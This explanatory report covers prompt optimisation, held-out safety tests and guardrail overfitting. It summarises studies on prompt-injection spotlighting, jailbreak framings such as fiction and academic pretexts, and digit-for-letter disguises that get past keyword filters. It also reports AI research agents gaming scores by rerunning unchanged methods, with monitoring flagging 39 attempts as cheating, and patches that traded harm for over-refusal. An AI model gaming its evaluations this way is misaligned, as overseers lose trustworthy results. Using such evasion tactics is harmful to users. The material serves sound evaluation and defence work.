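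Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tightened the bound for small test sets by giving the language model a hint about the task before measuring a prompt's probability. They tuned prompts that ask Gemini 2.0 Flash whether an online comment is hate speech, a job a guardrail might do. They told the language model that the task was to find labels for hate speech, and the prompt "Is this hate speech?" then had a negative log-probability of only 17.4 nats. With 160 examples and 90% confidence, their bound limited this prompt's error to 46.8%, while its measured error on test comments was 11.2%. Developers can also use some of the tests to find a better hint, as long as they calculate the theorem's margin from only the remaining tests.

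Madras and colleagues say the earlier bound guarantees nothing below about 1,000 examples. That slightly overstates its weakness, since Akinwande and colleagues used 200 images in ten classes to get an error limit of 63%, where random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. An error limit of 63% would still be too high for a pharmacy.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that the number of tests a prompt needs grows in proportion to its length, and that no theorem covering all models and all tasks can do much better. Their guarantee treats every string of tokens as equally likely, so it is very loose. For a 100-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 2,000 tests, the margin is above 200 points.

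The other half of their proof constructs a model that treats its prompt as a code number. Every possible set of tests has its own code, and given a code, the model answers exactly those tests correctly. By their formula, a prompt of about 80 tokens is enough to make the score on 200 tests at least 90 points higher than the true pass rate. Nobody would build such a model on purpose, so this is a worst case, like Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack. Only experiments can show how much ordinary tuning inflates a score.

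### Tuning on a few dozen examples

Akinwande and colleagues' own results look much worse on small samples. When their program had only 20 CIFAR-10 images per class, 200 in all, it reached a training error of 2.0% but a test error of 13.8%. A simple classifier they trained on CLIP's internal representations of the same 200 images had a training error of 0% and a test error of only 3.8%. Searching for words did not prevent overfitting here, and it worked less well than adjusting a classifier's numerical weights.

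The gap was even larger on CIFAR-100, at 21 points, although 20 images for each of its 100 classes made 2,000 images, ten times as many. The program also had to write ten times as many descriptions, which fits the idea that the number of tests matters only relative to the amount of text fitted to them.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tuned the two system prompts of a GPT-5.4 agent that searches news articles and writes reports with citations. A second model, GPT-5.5, rewrote the prompts using the agent's attempts at 24 training tasks and the judges' comments. The optimiser then chose among the original and six rewrites by their average scores on another 24 tasks. Scores ran from 0 to 1. A wrong answer scored 0, and otherwise the score depended on whether the cited pages existed and supported the claims.

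| Tasks | Number | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Used to choose the winner | 24 | 0.202 |
| Read by the optimiser | 24 | 0.090 |
| New, on the topics it had read about | 96 | 0.112 |
| New, on other topics | 500 | 0.079 |

A team that reported the first row would have overstated the improvement on new topics by a factor of about 2.6.

The second row is surprising because nearly half of the winning prompts, by word count, was an answer key listing training questions with their answers and source addresses, yet the key hardly helped even on those questions. The agent already got about 92% of them right with its original prompts, and several entries in the key didn't match the official answers. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the large gain in the first row came from luck in choosing a winner on 24 noisy scores. Two further searches with different random seeds support this. Across the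 three searches, the gain on new topics stayed between 0.079 and 0.130, but the first-row gain exceeded it by anywhere from 0.034 to 0.160. We'd expect that excess to be steadier if memorised answers had caused it.

An answer key didn't help the research agent, but one in the pharmacy's prompt might improve its safety test results. Most of the research agent's room for improvement was in its citations, which a list of answers doesn't fix. In a safety test, the judge usually marks the reply itself.

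With a development set of 24 examples, a single answer can decide which configuration is chosen. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, two configurations tied on the development set, each getting one more example right than the original prompts. On the 120 held-out examples, one got seven more right than the original prompts and the other got three fewer. Rerunning the original prompts changed their score by about four examples, so even the gain of seven is uncertain.

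### Fixing some answers and breaking others

An average gain on new inputs also doesn't show how results changed on individual questions. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, in up to three rounds. The tasks included mathematics, privacy and law. In the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 points on held-out ones, so about two thirds of the gain carried over.

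The improvement held up much less well on one legal task, in which the model had to decide whether a piece of evidence was hearsay, roughly an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Tuning the prompt raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on 25 validation questions from 76% to 96%. On 49 held-out questions, the number of correct answers rose only from 35 to 36, because the new prompt corrected seven answers but introduced six new errors.

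A reviewer who checked that prompt for copied tests would have found nothing wrong. It was a six-step procedure for classifying evidence, with no names or facts from the examples. GPT-5's instructions were to prefer general rules and not to reuse any scenario it had seen, even with the names changed. For a pharmacy, the six new errors might matter more than the seven it fixed, particularly if customers relied on the old answers.

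Some answers change between runs of the same prompt. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 questions about following instructions, one answer changed from right to wrong. An edited prompt for the same task and model changed ten answers. These are single comparisons, but they suggest that randomness explains only a small part of the changes.

Mitra and Mahmud also ran the experiment that most resembles the pharmacy's loop. In the ordinary version, GPT-5 was given 30 training questions about hearsay, and accuracy on 64 held-out questions rose from 68.8% to 73.4%. In the second version, GPT-5 was given the 64 held-out questions as feedback, and accuracy on them rose to 95.3%.

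The 22-point difference isn't a clean measure of overfitting, because nobody scored the second prompt on further questions. It may have been better than the first, since GPT-5 had more examples to learn from. If it would also get 73% right on new questions, the whole 22 points are inflation. Each version had only one run, and both runs used an earlier form of the optimiser. Still, the result shows how far a score can rise in two rounds when the editor reads the questions used for scoring.

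### Prompts that grow longer and narrower

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, studied how prompts change over repeated edits. In object counting, an optimiser might add "list each item before counting", which helps with every question. It might also add that tomatoes count as vegetables, which helps only when a question mentions tomatoes. Fu and colleagues define a prompt's inefficiency as

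length in tokens × (1 − average scope),

where a rule's scope runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how relevant the rule is across the inputs the prompt should handle. A long prompt is fine by this measure if its rules apply widely. A prompt full of tomato rules gets worse with each one.

The researchers tested two existing optimisers, TextGrad and REVOLVE, which rewrite a prompt in response to a model's criticism of the answers. The optimisers tuned prompts on easy tasks, such as working out the order of three objects from a set of clues. The researchers then tried the prompts on harder versions with five or seven objects, and on models other than the one used for tuning. For comparison, they used a fixed prompt that told the model to reason step by step.

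TextGrad's prompts did worse than the fixed prompt in 14 of 24 comparisons, although six of those differences were under a point. On one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, REVOLVE's prompts did worse on all six tasks, by between 1.4 and 13.6 points. But on Llama 3.1, accuracy at tracking seven shuffled objects was about 66% with either optimiser's prompt, compared with 48.5% with the fixed prompt.

The tasks and the models both changed, so these results show the effect of distribution shift on tuned prompts. Fu and colleagues note that a prompt can do well on held-out tests from the original source and still fail on harder variants. A pharmacy faces a similar shift if it tunes its prompt on short questions and then gets long ones, or if its vendor replaces the model.

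Fu and colleagues' optimiser, TextReg, classifies each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for one case, or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also checks each rewrite for added length and narrower rules, and asks for repairs when it finds either. Its prompts matched or beat the fixed prompt in 22 of the 24 comparisons. Disabling the correction filter lowered average accuracy on all four models. TextReg has to rely on a language model to judge which rules are narrow, because nobody can measure scope directly. A rule can sound general without transferring, as happened with the hearsay prompt.

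People wrote narrow rules for agents before optimisers did. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) criticised a leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of websites, because it contained policies hand-coded for the kinds of task in that benchmark. One policy reached a user's profile page by adding a fixed ending to the web address. That policy would stop working if the site changed its addresses. Claude Opus automated this kind of rule-writing when it wrote the household programs for ALFWorld.

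A general rule can also do harm. Commey's stricter instructions about output format made both of his models better at extracting data, but his generic rules made Qwen 2.5 worse at answering from documents. Nobody had fitted those rules to particular tests, but they still suited one task and not another. A prompt that serves several tasks therefore needs tests for each.

### Conditions that favour transfer

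In the hate speech experiment, Madras and colleagues also tuned a prompt for accuracy alone. The result was a 30-word question about intent to cause harm that listed protected characteristics. It had the lowest error on the tuning examples, 8.7%, but its error on test comments was 14.1%. A search that penalised unlikely text produced "Is this hate speech?", which had a tuning error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%. The long question's advantage did not carry over to the test comments, but the test errors are too close to show that the short question is better.

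Lumer and colleagues shortened a tuned prompt by deleting the answer key and keeping the general rules, such as making one claim per citation and checking that the page supports it. On 100 held-out tasks, the rules alone gave a gain of 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. They call the shortened prompt a hand-written baseline, but the optimiser had found the rules, so the result doesn't show that a person would have thought of them. With only 100 tasks, the gain from the rules could also be due to chance.

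To write a general rule, an editor needs to know what went wrong. When Lumer and colleagues gave their optimiser separate comments on each aspect of the citations, the gain on held-out tasks averaged 0.075. When they gave it a single overall number, performance on held-out tasks fell by 0.021, though there were only two runs of each kind. On leaderboards, more detailed scores gave Allouah and Duchi's attacker more to exploit, but an editor trying to fix the product can use the same detail to find the cause of a failure. Hiding all the details from developers could therefore reduce real improvement along with overfitting.

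Tuned prompts are more likely to hold up when there are many varied tests relative to the amount of text. Akinwande and colleagues tuned prompts on 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the error rate was less than two percentage points higher than with the full set. Their prompts totaled 50 tokens, in ten descriptions of five tokens each. A system prompt with fifteen patches is many times longer, and tests that share a template add much less information than separate photographs do.

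The small gaps on image collections were measured between random samples from one source, with CLIP unchanged throughout. The pharmacy's customers differ from its test writers more than those samples differ from each other. Its developers also made fifteen patches with only 200 tests, so the image results give them little reason to expect the 100% pass rate to hold.

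## What happens when safety prompts and guardrails meet new tests?

Edited safety prompts and guardrails usually keep part of their improvement on new tests. Problems tend to appear in kinds of harm that the development tests barely covered, in refusals of harmless requests, or after a move to a different model. Few studies have measured this for safety, and many of the differences they found are too small to distinguish from chance. The closest match to the pharmacy's situation is an experiment at Intel, in which a program and then the researchers edited a safety prompt and the filters around it.

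### An automatic editor

Khan, K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, wrapped off-the-shelf chat models in what they call a harness. It has four parts:

- a safety prompt;
- keyword rules that look for signs of an attack or a harmful topic and add matching guidance to the prompt;
- *spotlighting*, which marks outside text, such as a customer's email, as data that the model shouldn't take instructions from;
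- an output filter that replaces risky step-by-step answers with a refusal.

The models' weights never changed. In each round, GPT-5.3-Codex read up to eight failures by Claude Haiku 4.5 and proposed one edit to the harness. The researchers' program then scored the old and new versions on 120 other development tests (90 attacks and 30 harmless requests). It kept the edit only if either the rate of unsafe replies or the rate of refusing harmless requests fell and the other didn't clearly rise. The researchers kept another 150 tests out of this process.

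Two of eleven distinct proposed patches passed both the automatic checks and the development tests. The checks rejected five before scoring, four of them because their wording weakened safety, and the development tests ruled out another four. Both remaining patches were meant to reduce over-refusal. The first instructed the model not to use general legal or terms-of-service grounds to refuse requests that fell outside a list of serious harms. The second began with the words "For benchmark tool-use tasks" and instructed the model to treat the tools and accounts in a task as available.

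The editing model had seen only benchmark failures, so it wrote a rule about benchmarks. Real customers don't bring benchmark tasks, so a model that read the rule literally would ignore it in deployment. A human reviewer would probably have noticed this flaw more easily than the one in the hearsay prompt, which sounded general but still failed to transfer.

The evidence for keeping that patch was also weak. The patch targeted refusals but left them unchanged on the development tests. It passed because unsafe replies fell from 1.1% to 0.0%, a difference of one reply out of 90.

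The study gives enough figures to compare Haiku's results with the hand-written first version and with both patches, on the development tests and on the 150 that the loop never used:

| | First version | After both patches |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, development | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Harmless requests refused, held-out | 28.8% | 23.4% |
| Unsafe replies to attacks, development | 1.1% | 0.0% |
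| Unsafe replies to attacks, held-out | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Refusals fell by 6.6 points on the development tests and 5.4 on the held-out ones, so most of the reduction carried over, and the two-prompt subtraction gives about one point of overfitting. Unsafe replies fell by about a point on the development tests but rose by about a point on the held-out ones, which gives about two points of overfitting. Each of these changes amounts to one or two answers, so chance could easily have produced them. The held-out tests also included two jailbreak styles, fiction and academic framing, that the editor had never seen.

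With no harness, Haiku refused every direct harmful request and every jailbreak. With the patched harness, it complied with 2.7% of them, and every harmful reply was either persuasive political misinformation or unlicensed professional advice framed as fiction. The base prompt's list of serious harms didn't include misinformation, and the patch told the model not to refuse things that weren't on the list. Khan and colleagues concluded that Haiku had treated this text as permission to comply. The editor could not have noticed the problem, because none of the failed tests it read involved misinformation.

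The pharmacy could easily make this mistake. Suppose its assistant refuses too many ordinary questions, and a developer adds "answer anything that isn't about overdoses, dangerous combinations or self-harm" to the prompt. The assistant's scores on the development tests improve. But the exceptions don't include forged prescriptions, so the assistant may now help with those, which it refused to do before the edit.

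### The same prompt on a second model

The researchers then ran the patched harness on GPT-5.3-Codex without editing it further. Codex complied with 1.3% of harmful requests without a harness, 5.3% with the hand-written first version and 10.7% with the patched version. On jailbreaks alone, the figures were 4%, 12% and 20%. Codex's harmful replies also covered more topics than Haiku's, including physical harm and adult content.

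The patches fixed over-refusal in Haiku. Codex hadn't refused any harmless requests, so the patches could only make it worse.

The result is only suggestive because Khan and colleagues ran each condition once on this model. The patched harness corrected four answers and spoiled ten, compared with no harness. If each change were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would happen 18% of the time. However, harmful compliance rose on every benchmark of harmful requests, which is harder to attribute to chance than the total alone. The hand-written harness had already raised harmful compliance before any automatic editing, so overfitting to the development tests can't explain the whole increase.

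### Rewriting after the results

The researchers then read the failures on the 150 held-out tests and rewrote the harness by hand, as most developers would. They named more kinds of harm, limited permissive instructions to requests that triggered no warning signs, and required every later patch to pass on both models. They had now used those 150 tests for development, so they switched to unused items from the same benchmarks, although the new jailbreaks shared templates with the old ones.

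The rewrite, with two further automatic patches, became version 12. Compared with no harness, version 12 lowered Haiku's unsafe rate on the unused items from 3.1% to 0.0% but raised Codex's from 4.5% to 5.4%. Spotlighting, one part of the harness, matched version 12 on Haiku at 0.0% and did better on Codex at 2.7%, with no safety prompt.

Some of these figures were wrong because of the judge. In many tests, the model had to summarize a customer's message that contained a planted instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. When Codex's summary merely mentioned the instruction, the judge often counted that as obeying it. The study also used a keyword detector to decide whether the models had refused harmless requests, and the detector agreed with a language model judge barely more often than chance.

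This judge failed safe answers, the opposite of the error in the pharmacy study, where the judge passed dangerous ones. Either error can make a useless edit look effective. Under the faulty judge, version 12 appeared to cut successful injections against Codex from 18% to 10%. In a later run with the corrected judge, Codex followed no planted instructions under any condition, even with no harness, so there had been little or nothing to improve.

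For a clean measurement, Khan and colleagues set aside 290 tests that no earlier step had touched and ran each model once per condition. They included a redesign that they had already rejected:

| | No harness | Spotlighting only | Version 12 | Rejected redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: unsafe replies | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Haiku: harmless requests refused | 28.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
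| Codex: unsafe replies | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Codex: harmless requests refused | 13.3% | 13.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

On these tests, version 12 did no worse than no harness on either measure for either model. Its advantages were small in absolute terms, and none was statistically significant. Haiku gave six unsafe replies to 215 attacks without the harness and one with it, and spotlighting alone did as well as the harness. Codex gave five without the harness and four with it. The largest change was in Codex's refusals of harmless requests, which fell from ten out of 75 to four.

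The rejected redesign did best on Codex's holdout. The researchers had turned it down because Haiku gave three unsafe replies on the development tests instead of two, although its total failures there had fallen from 23 to 21. A difference of one reply had also been enough for them to accept the patch about benchmark tasks, and here it may have led them to reject the best version. Comparing small counts this strictly will lead developers to accept some changes they should reject and reject some they should accept.

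Khan and colleagues were right not to reverse their decision after seeing the holdout results, because they had no unused tests left to check a version chosen using those results.

Another rejected redesign shows the risk of shortening a prompt. Because spotlighting had worked so well alone, the researchers tried a much shorter prompt for requests that triggered no warning signs. Codex's unsafe replies on the development tests rose from two to eight, including help with posting a fabricated exposé of a company. The long prompt had been preventing harm that the keyword rules couldn't detect. The libtiff patch that deleted a security check was a similar mistake, but here the development tests caught it.

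### A guardrail that kept improving

Results look better for a filter that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents, described in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026). A language model checks each message against a written list of what the agent is for and blocks messages that don't fit. When the filter makes mistakes, developers reword the list without changing the model's weights.

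The researchers tested this on 2,000 messages to and from four imaginary assistants, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. About half were legitimate, and the rest were attacks or requests outside the assistant's job. With the first list, the filter approved 9.9% of the messages it should have blocked. After the researchers studied the errors and revised the wording once to make it more precise, this fell to 4.7%, with no increase in wrongly blocked messages.

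Those scores could be inflated, since errors on these messages had guided the rewording. The researchers therefore split the messages into three parts and scored each version of the list on a part that, by their account, hadn't influenced it:

| Version of the list | Scored on | Accuracy | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Part 1 | 91.9% | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| Second | Part 2 | 96.1% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
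| Third | Part 3 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The first revision's gain of 4.2 points is more than three times its standard error, so it's unlikely to be luck. The second revision's gain of 0.6 points could easily be chance. With that revision, wrong approvals fell from roughly 17 to 9, but wrong blocks rose from roughly 9 to 13.

Pal and colleagues take the steady rise in accuracy as confirmation that the gains aren't overfitting. That is plausible for the first revision, but the test has weaknesses:

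- Each version ran on a different part, and the published results don't show an old version on a new part. If part 3 happened to be easier, the third list would look better than it is. Running all three lists on part 3 would have settled this.
- The paper describes the second version as the list from the main experiment, which the researchers had scored on all 2,000 messages. It isn't clear how they kept errors in part 2 from influencing it.
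- A few hundred of the messages came from attack templates with different names and amounts filled in, so messages from one template probably ended up in more than one part.
- The researchers based the correct labels on the same lists that the filter reads. A clearer list moves the filter closer to those labels almost by construction, whereas real customers may disagree with the list about what the assistant is for.

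Even so, there are good reasons to expect this loop to overfit less than Intel's. The edits clarified one description of the assistant's job instead of adding separate permissions and exceptions. The filter also only decides whether to approve or block, while a system prompt affects everything the model writes. And the researchers had hundreds of messages in each part to learn from, while Intel's editor saw only eight failures at a time.

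Uber reports that in production the filter wrongly blocks under 1% of messages and wrongly approves under 2%. Live traffic is a more demanding test than a split benchmark, but these are Uber's own figures, and it doesn't break them down.

### Reading a large drop

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, the 2025 comparison of guard models, reports a much larger drop on new tests. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones. Every model did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 points, although nobody edited a prompt between the two measurements.

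Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guard model that approved everything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 31 points without any overfitting. The mix accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's fall from 51.1% to 24.8%, because its separate scores for harmless and harmful prompts imply that it caught roughly one harmful prompt in five in both sets.

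The mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result. By the same calculation, it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones. The remaining explanations are contamination and harder prompts. The new prompts were written for the study to hide harmful aims behind professional pretexts, such as a security test or a research project, in styles chosen because they seemed likely to work.

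Some of the new labels are debatable too. One prompt listed among the research-framed attacks is a question about how an organisation would detect and mitigate a disinformation campaign. A guard model that approves it may simply have a different standard.

To tell whether contamination or harder prompts caused Qwen3Guard's drop, someone would have to write new prompts that are as openly harmful as the old ones. If Qwen3Guard still caught 90% of those, the hidden aims probably caused the drop, but if it caught only 60%, contamination would be the more likely cause. The 57-point gap shows that public scores are a poor guide to performance on disguised requests, but the cause is unclear without that comparison.

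*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison, in which the requests stayed the same and the surrounding text changed. Many assistants look up documents and attach them to the user's question before the model answers. The researchers asked five guard models to judge 6,795 harmful requests, both alone and with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached to each.

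On average, the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. For Llama Guard 4, 24% of verdicts changed. Even one passage had most of the effect. Guard models that judged answers instead of requests changed 8.4% of their verdicts, and in a sample that people checked, 64% of the changes were for the worse.

The requests were identical, so harder requests or debatable labels can't explain the changes. The pharmacy's guardrail might therefore pass a test of 200 bare questions but miss some of the same questions once the website attaches a medicine leaflet to each one. These misses would be a result of distribution shift rather than overfitting.

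### Improving several benchmarks at once

Intel's editor kept two patches, so we can infer little from it about what happens after a hundred rounds. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a much longer search at Anthropic, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, trained the weights of small open models, so the results don't show how prompt text generalises. But the agents worked in the same loop, proposing a change, scoring it on known benchmarks, and building on whatever scored best.

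The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and tried about 150 methods for most of them. They knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve and saw the scores, but never saw the test questions. The score for each problem was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark not used in the search.

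The results were quite different when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. In one experiment on prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made results 11.9% worse on a third, neither of which had been used to choose it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark, but their chart also shows it closing 69.4% of the gap on another unseen benchmark, so "unreliable" seems a fairer description.

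A larger experiment on jailbreaks supports their conclusion better. Three teams of agents each worked on a different benchmark and together trained 453 methods. On the three benchmarks, the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three other benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Each winning method improved results on one of these benchmarks and worsened them on the other two.

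These agents couldn't read any of the tests, so they can't have fitted their methods to the wording of particular questions, as happened with the pharmacy's word filter. But each benchmark has its own style of attack and its own judge, and scores alone were enough to push the search toward methods that suited that style and judge. The pharmacy's 200 tests were all written by the same few people and marked by one judge, so they are closer to a single benchmark than to five.

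Some of the agents also relied on luck. The researchers' monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One such rerun reached the top three for its problem, but none of the flagged attempts won.

Beyond a certain point, higher scores also seemed to stop improving safety. The researchers used a second AI system to hold adversarial conversations with some of the trained models, then rated the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. With only four methods rated for each problem, this evidence is only suggestive, and Chen and colleagues treat it as an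 open question. The small models may have had little room left to improve.

### Paying for safety with refusals

The Anthropic experiments show that searching for better safety scores strongly favors methods that make the model refuse more. In the single-benchmark jailbreak experiment, a separate check rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On the HarmBench benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. With one rejected method, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, while the check required at least 58%.

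The same thing happened when Chen and colleagues worked on ten problems at once in a larger model. Of 73 rejected attempts, 69 increased over-refusal. The best rejected attempt scored 48.0 and the best accepted one 21.6, so without the check the researchers would have picked a model that refused harmless requests much more often.

In Uber's tests, Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to a filter that already had a list of permitted ones. The filter then caught 27 more of the messages it should have blocked, but it also blocked 46 more legitimate ones. A pharmacy might accept that trade-off, since a wrongly blocked customer can ask a pharmacist, but a customer who gets an answer that should have been blocked could die.

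But half of Uber's test messages were ones that the filter should block, and very few of a pharmacy's customers are attackers. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 messages should be blocked. At the same error rates, the extra list would catch about three more of those and block about 450 more legitimate questions. A test suite full of attacks greatly understates how many legitimate questions a strict patch would block for each extra attack it catches.

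In the last round of the Intel study, Khan and colleagues removed or reworded instructions encouraging models to help when a request raised no warning signs. Refusals of harmless tasks involving tools rose by 4 to 28 points on all four models they tried, while the overall rate of unsafe replies didn't change significantly. They describe this as a real trade-off in which any fix has a downside.

How reliably a check detects these side effects depends on its size. The Anthropic researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but they used 200 or 300 questions per ability, so a method failed only if a score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Intel's rule, by contrast, was too sensitive, because a single reply was enough to reject a redesign.

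### What carries over to other models

In that last round, Khan and colleagues also tried version 12, which they had developed on Haiku 4.5 and Codex, on six models with 300 new tests. It helped the two weakest models most. The unsafe rate fell from 12.9% to 7.1% on MAI Code 1.1 Flash and from 10.2% to 3.6% on Gemma 4 31B. The rate didn't change significantly on the other four models, though it rose slightly on GLM-5.3 Flash, from 4.0% to 4.9%.

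Even the two successes are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers ran 18 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance. But the pattern makes sense, because a model that already refuses nearly every attack has little to gain from a safety prompt and can still lose something.

The keyword rules don't seem to have caused the benefit. Models responded no more safely to attacks that triggered a rule than to attacks that didn't. Of the 34 patterns in the rules, 16 never matched anything in any test set. Simple disguises, such as swapping letters for similar-looking digits, cut the share of attacks that the rules flagged from 38.7% to 0.4%.

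Disguised attacks got past the rules, and whenever no rule matched, the harness sent the model a message saying that no sign of harm had been detected and that it should complete the task. On these attacks, MAI Code 1.1 Flash completed 28% of harmful tool tasks with the harness and 12% without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% with the harness and 0% without it. There were only 25 such tasks, so each one changes the rate by four percentage points, but the mechanism is plausible. A narrow filter and a permissive instruction together made the product less safe than the model alone. When the researchers reworded the instruction so that it no longer implied the request was safe, completions fell to 8% for MAI Code 1.1 Flash and 0% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

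Spotlighting carried over best, stopping every successful injection on all six models. It describes how to treat any outside text, so it doesn't depend on recognising a particular attack. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Guardian Agent Bench* with checks for missing details, skipped steps and needless actions in an agent's use of tools. The checks beat a safety prompt by 2.8 to 7.7 points on all six models tested in that study. But the researchers designed the checks around failures they had already observed, so some of that advantage may not appear on new tasks.

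Gains from Anthropic's selected methods held up on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had worked on, so the methods appear to have transferred much better than Intel's prompt. But Chen and colleagues retrained each larger model with the same method, so the training could respond to that model's own faults. Copying a finished prompt to a new model doesn't allow for this. When the pharmacy's vendor replaces its model, the closest equivalent to retraining would be to run the new model without the fifteen patches, see which failures it has, and keep only the patches that still help.

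## How should a held-out safety test be built, and how often can it be used?

A team needs three sets of tests: one that developers can read while fixing the prompt, one that returns only a pass or a fail, and one to run once before launch. If the pass-or-fail set has 300 tests, a score could be off by 10 to 13 percentage points after ten uses, depending on how developers react to the verdicts. The possible error is much smaller for a perfect score, as long as the tests are independent and the people editing the prompt haven't read them.

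### Three sets

The pharmacy's developers already have a development set, the 200 tests they read and used to patch the prompt. They can run it as often as they like, but its score is no evidence of how well the prompt handles new questions. Suppose the pharmacy pays for 600 more tests and hides them from the developers, using 300 as a *gate set* and 300 as a *final set*.

When a prompt looks ready, someone outside the team runs it on the gate set and reports only whether it met a standard fixed in advance, such as no more than three failures. If it didn't, the developers go back to the development set and write more tests of their own to find the weakness. Nobody uses the final set until a prompt has passed the gate and the pharmacy intends to launch it. The score on that set is the one to publish, much like the private score that decides a Kaggle competition.

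The gate can't do both jobs, because developers edit the prompt in response to its results. A team that fails six times and passes on the seventh may have improved the prompt or just been lucky. The final set hasn't influenced the prompt, so its score has neither problem, but if developers edit the prompt after it fails, they need a new final set to get a clean score. Khan and colleagues were in this position at Intel when their rejected redesign did well on the last unused tests.

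### Keeping test families together

Assigning tests to the sets at random splits up families of similar tests. If a pool is divided randomly into two equal halves, a family of four tests has about an 88% chance of ending up in both. The four requests for a lethal dose "for a novel I'm writing" would then probably appear in both sets. A patch that blocks the word "novel" would pass the unseen tests too, and it would be approved even though a user could get past it by saying "screenplay" instead.

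The person splitting the tests should therefore put each family entirely in one set. If all the requests involving a novel go into the development set and all those involving a screenplay into the gate set, the word filter fails the gate, but the instruction never to give lethal doses can pass it.

How broad a family should be is less obvious. Grouping by template keeps the four novel requests together but might still put another story pretext with nearly the same wording in the gate set. Grouping by harm is too broad, since the developers might never see a privacy test while the gate set was full of them. A reasonable compromise is to put every harm in all three sets but use different tactics in each. The gate score then estimates how well the assistant handles tactics its developers haven't seen. This estimate is probably pessimistic for ordinary customers, who mostly ask familiar things,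 and more realistic for attackers.

Splitting by family doesn't remove a quirk that all the tests share, such as the stock sentence in the LiveMath questions. If the same three people write every test, their habits will show up in all three sets. The pharmacy could reduce this problem by having different people write the final set.

### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose a prompt passes all 300 tests in the final set. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, and lower when *p* is higher.

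The general version is called the *rule of three*. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 200 tests the limit is 1.5%. The pharmacy would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower it to one in a thousand. Failures raise the limit, so with 300 tests it is 1.6% after one failure and 2.6% after three.

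The limit applies separately to each kind of test. If 200 of the 300 tests are dangerous requests and 100 are harmless ones, a perfect score puts an upper limit of 1.5% on the rate of dangerous answers and 3% on the rate of over-refusal. Both limits cover only failures that the judge detects.

Families weaken the rule considerably. If the 300 tests come from 60 families of five, and the tests in a family always pass or fail together, the limit rises from 1% to 3/60, or 5%. Most families will be less uniform than that. A standard approximation divides the number of tests by

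1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the family size and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 tests are worth about 100, and the limit is roughly 3%.

The gate and final sets should have many families with one or two tests each. The development set can have more tests per family, because several versions of a test help a developer notice that a patch is too narrow. Repeated runs don't add families. Running 30 tests ten times each shows how much the model's answers vary on those 30 tests, but it doesn't give a sample of 300 different tests.

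### What each verdict costs

The rule of three assumes that test results did not influence the prompt. That holds for the final set but not for the gate set after its first use. For the gate set, we can still use the union bound if we count every prompt the developers could have submitted, including those they would have written if the verdicts had been different. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) apply this argument to pass and fail verdicts in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*.

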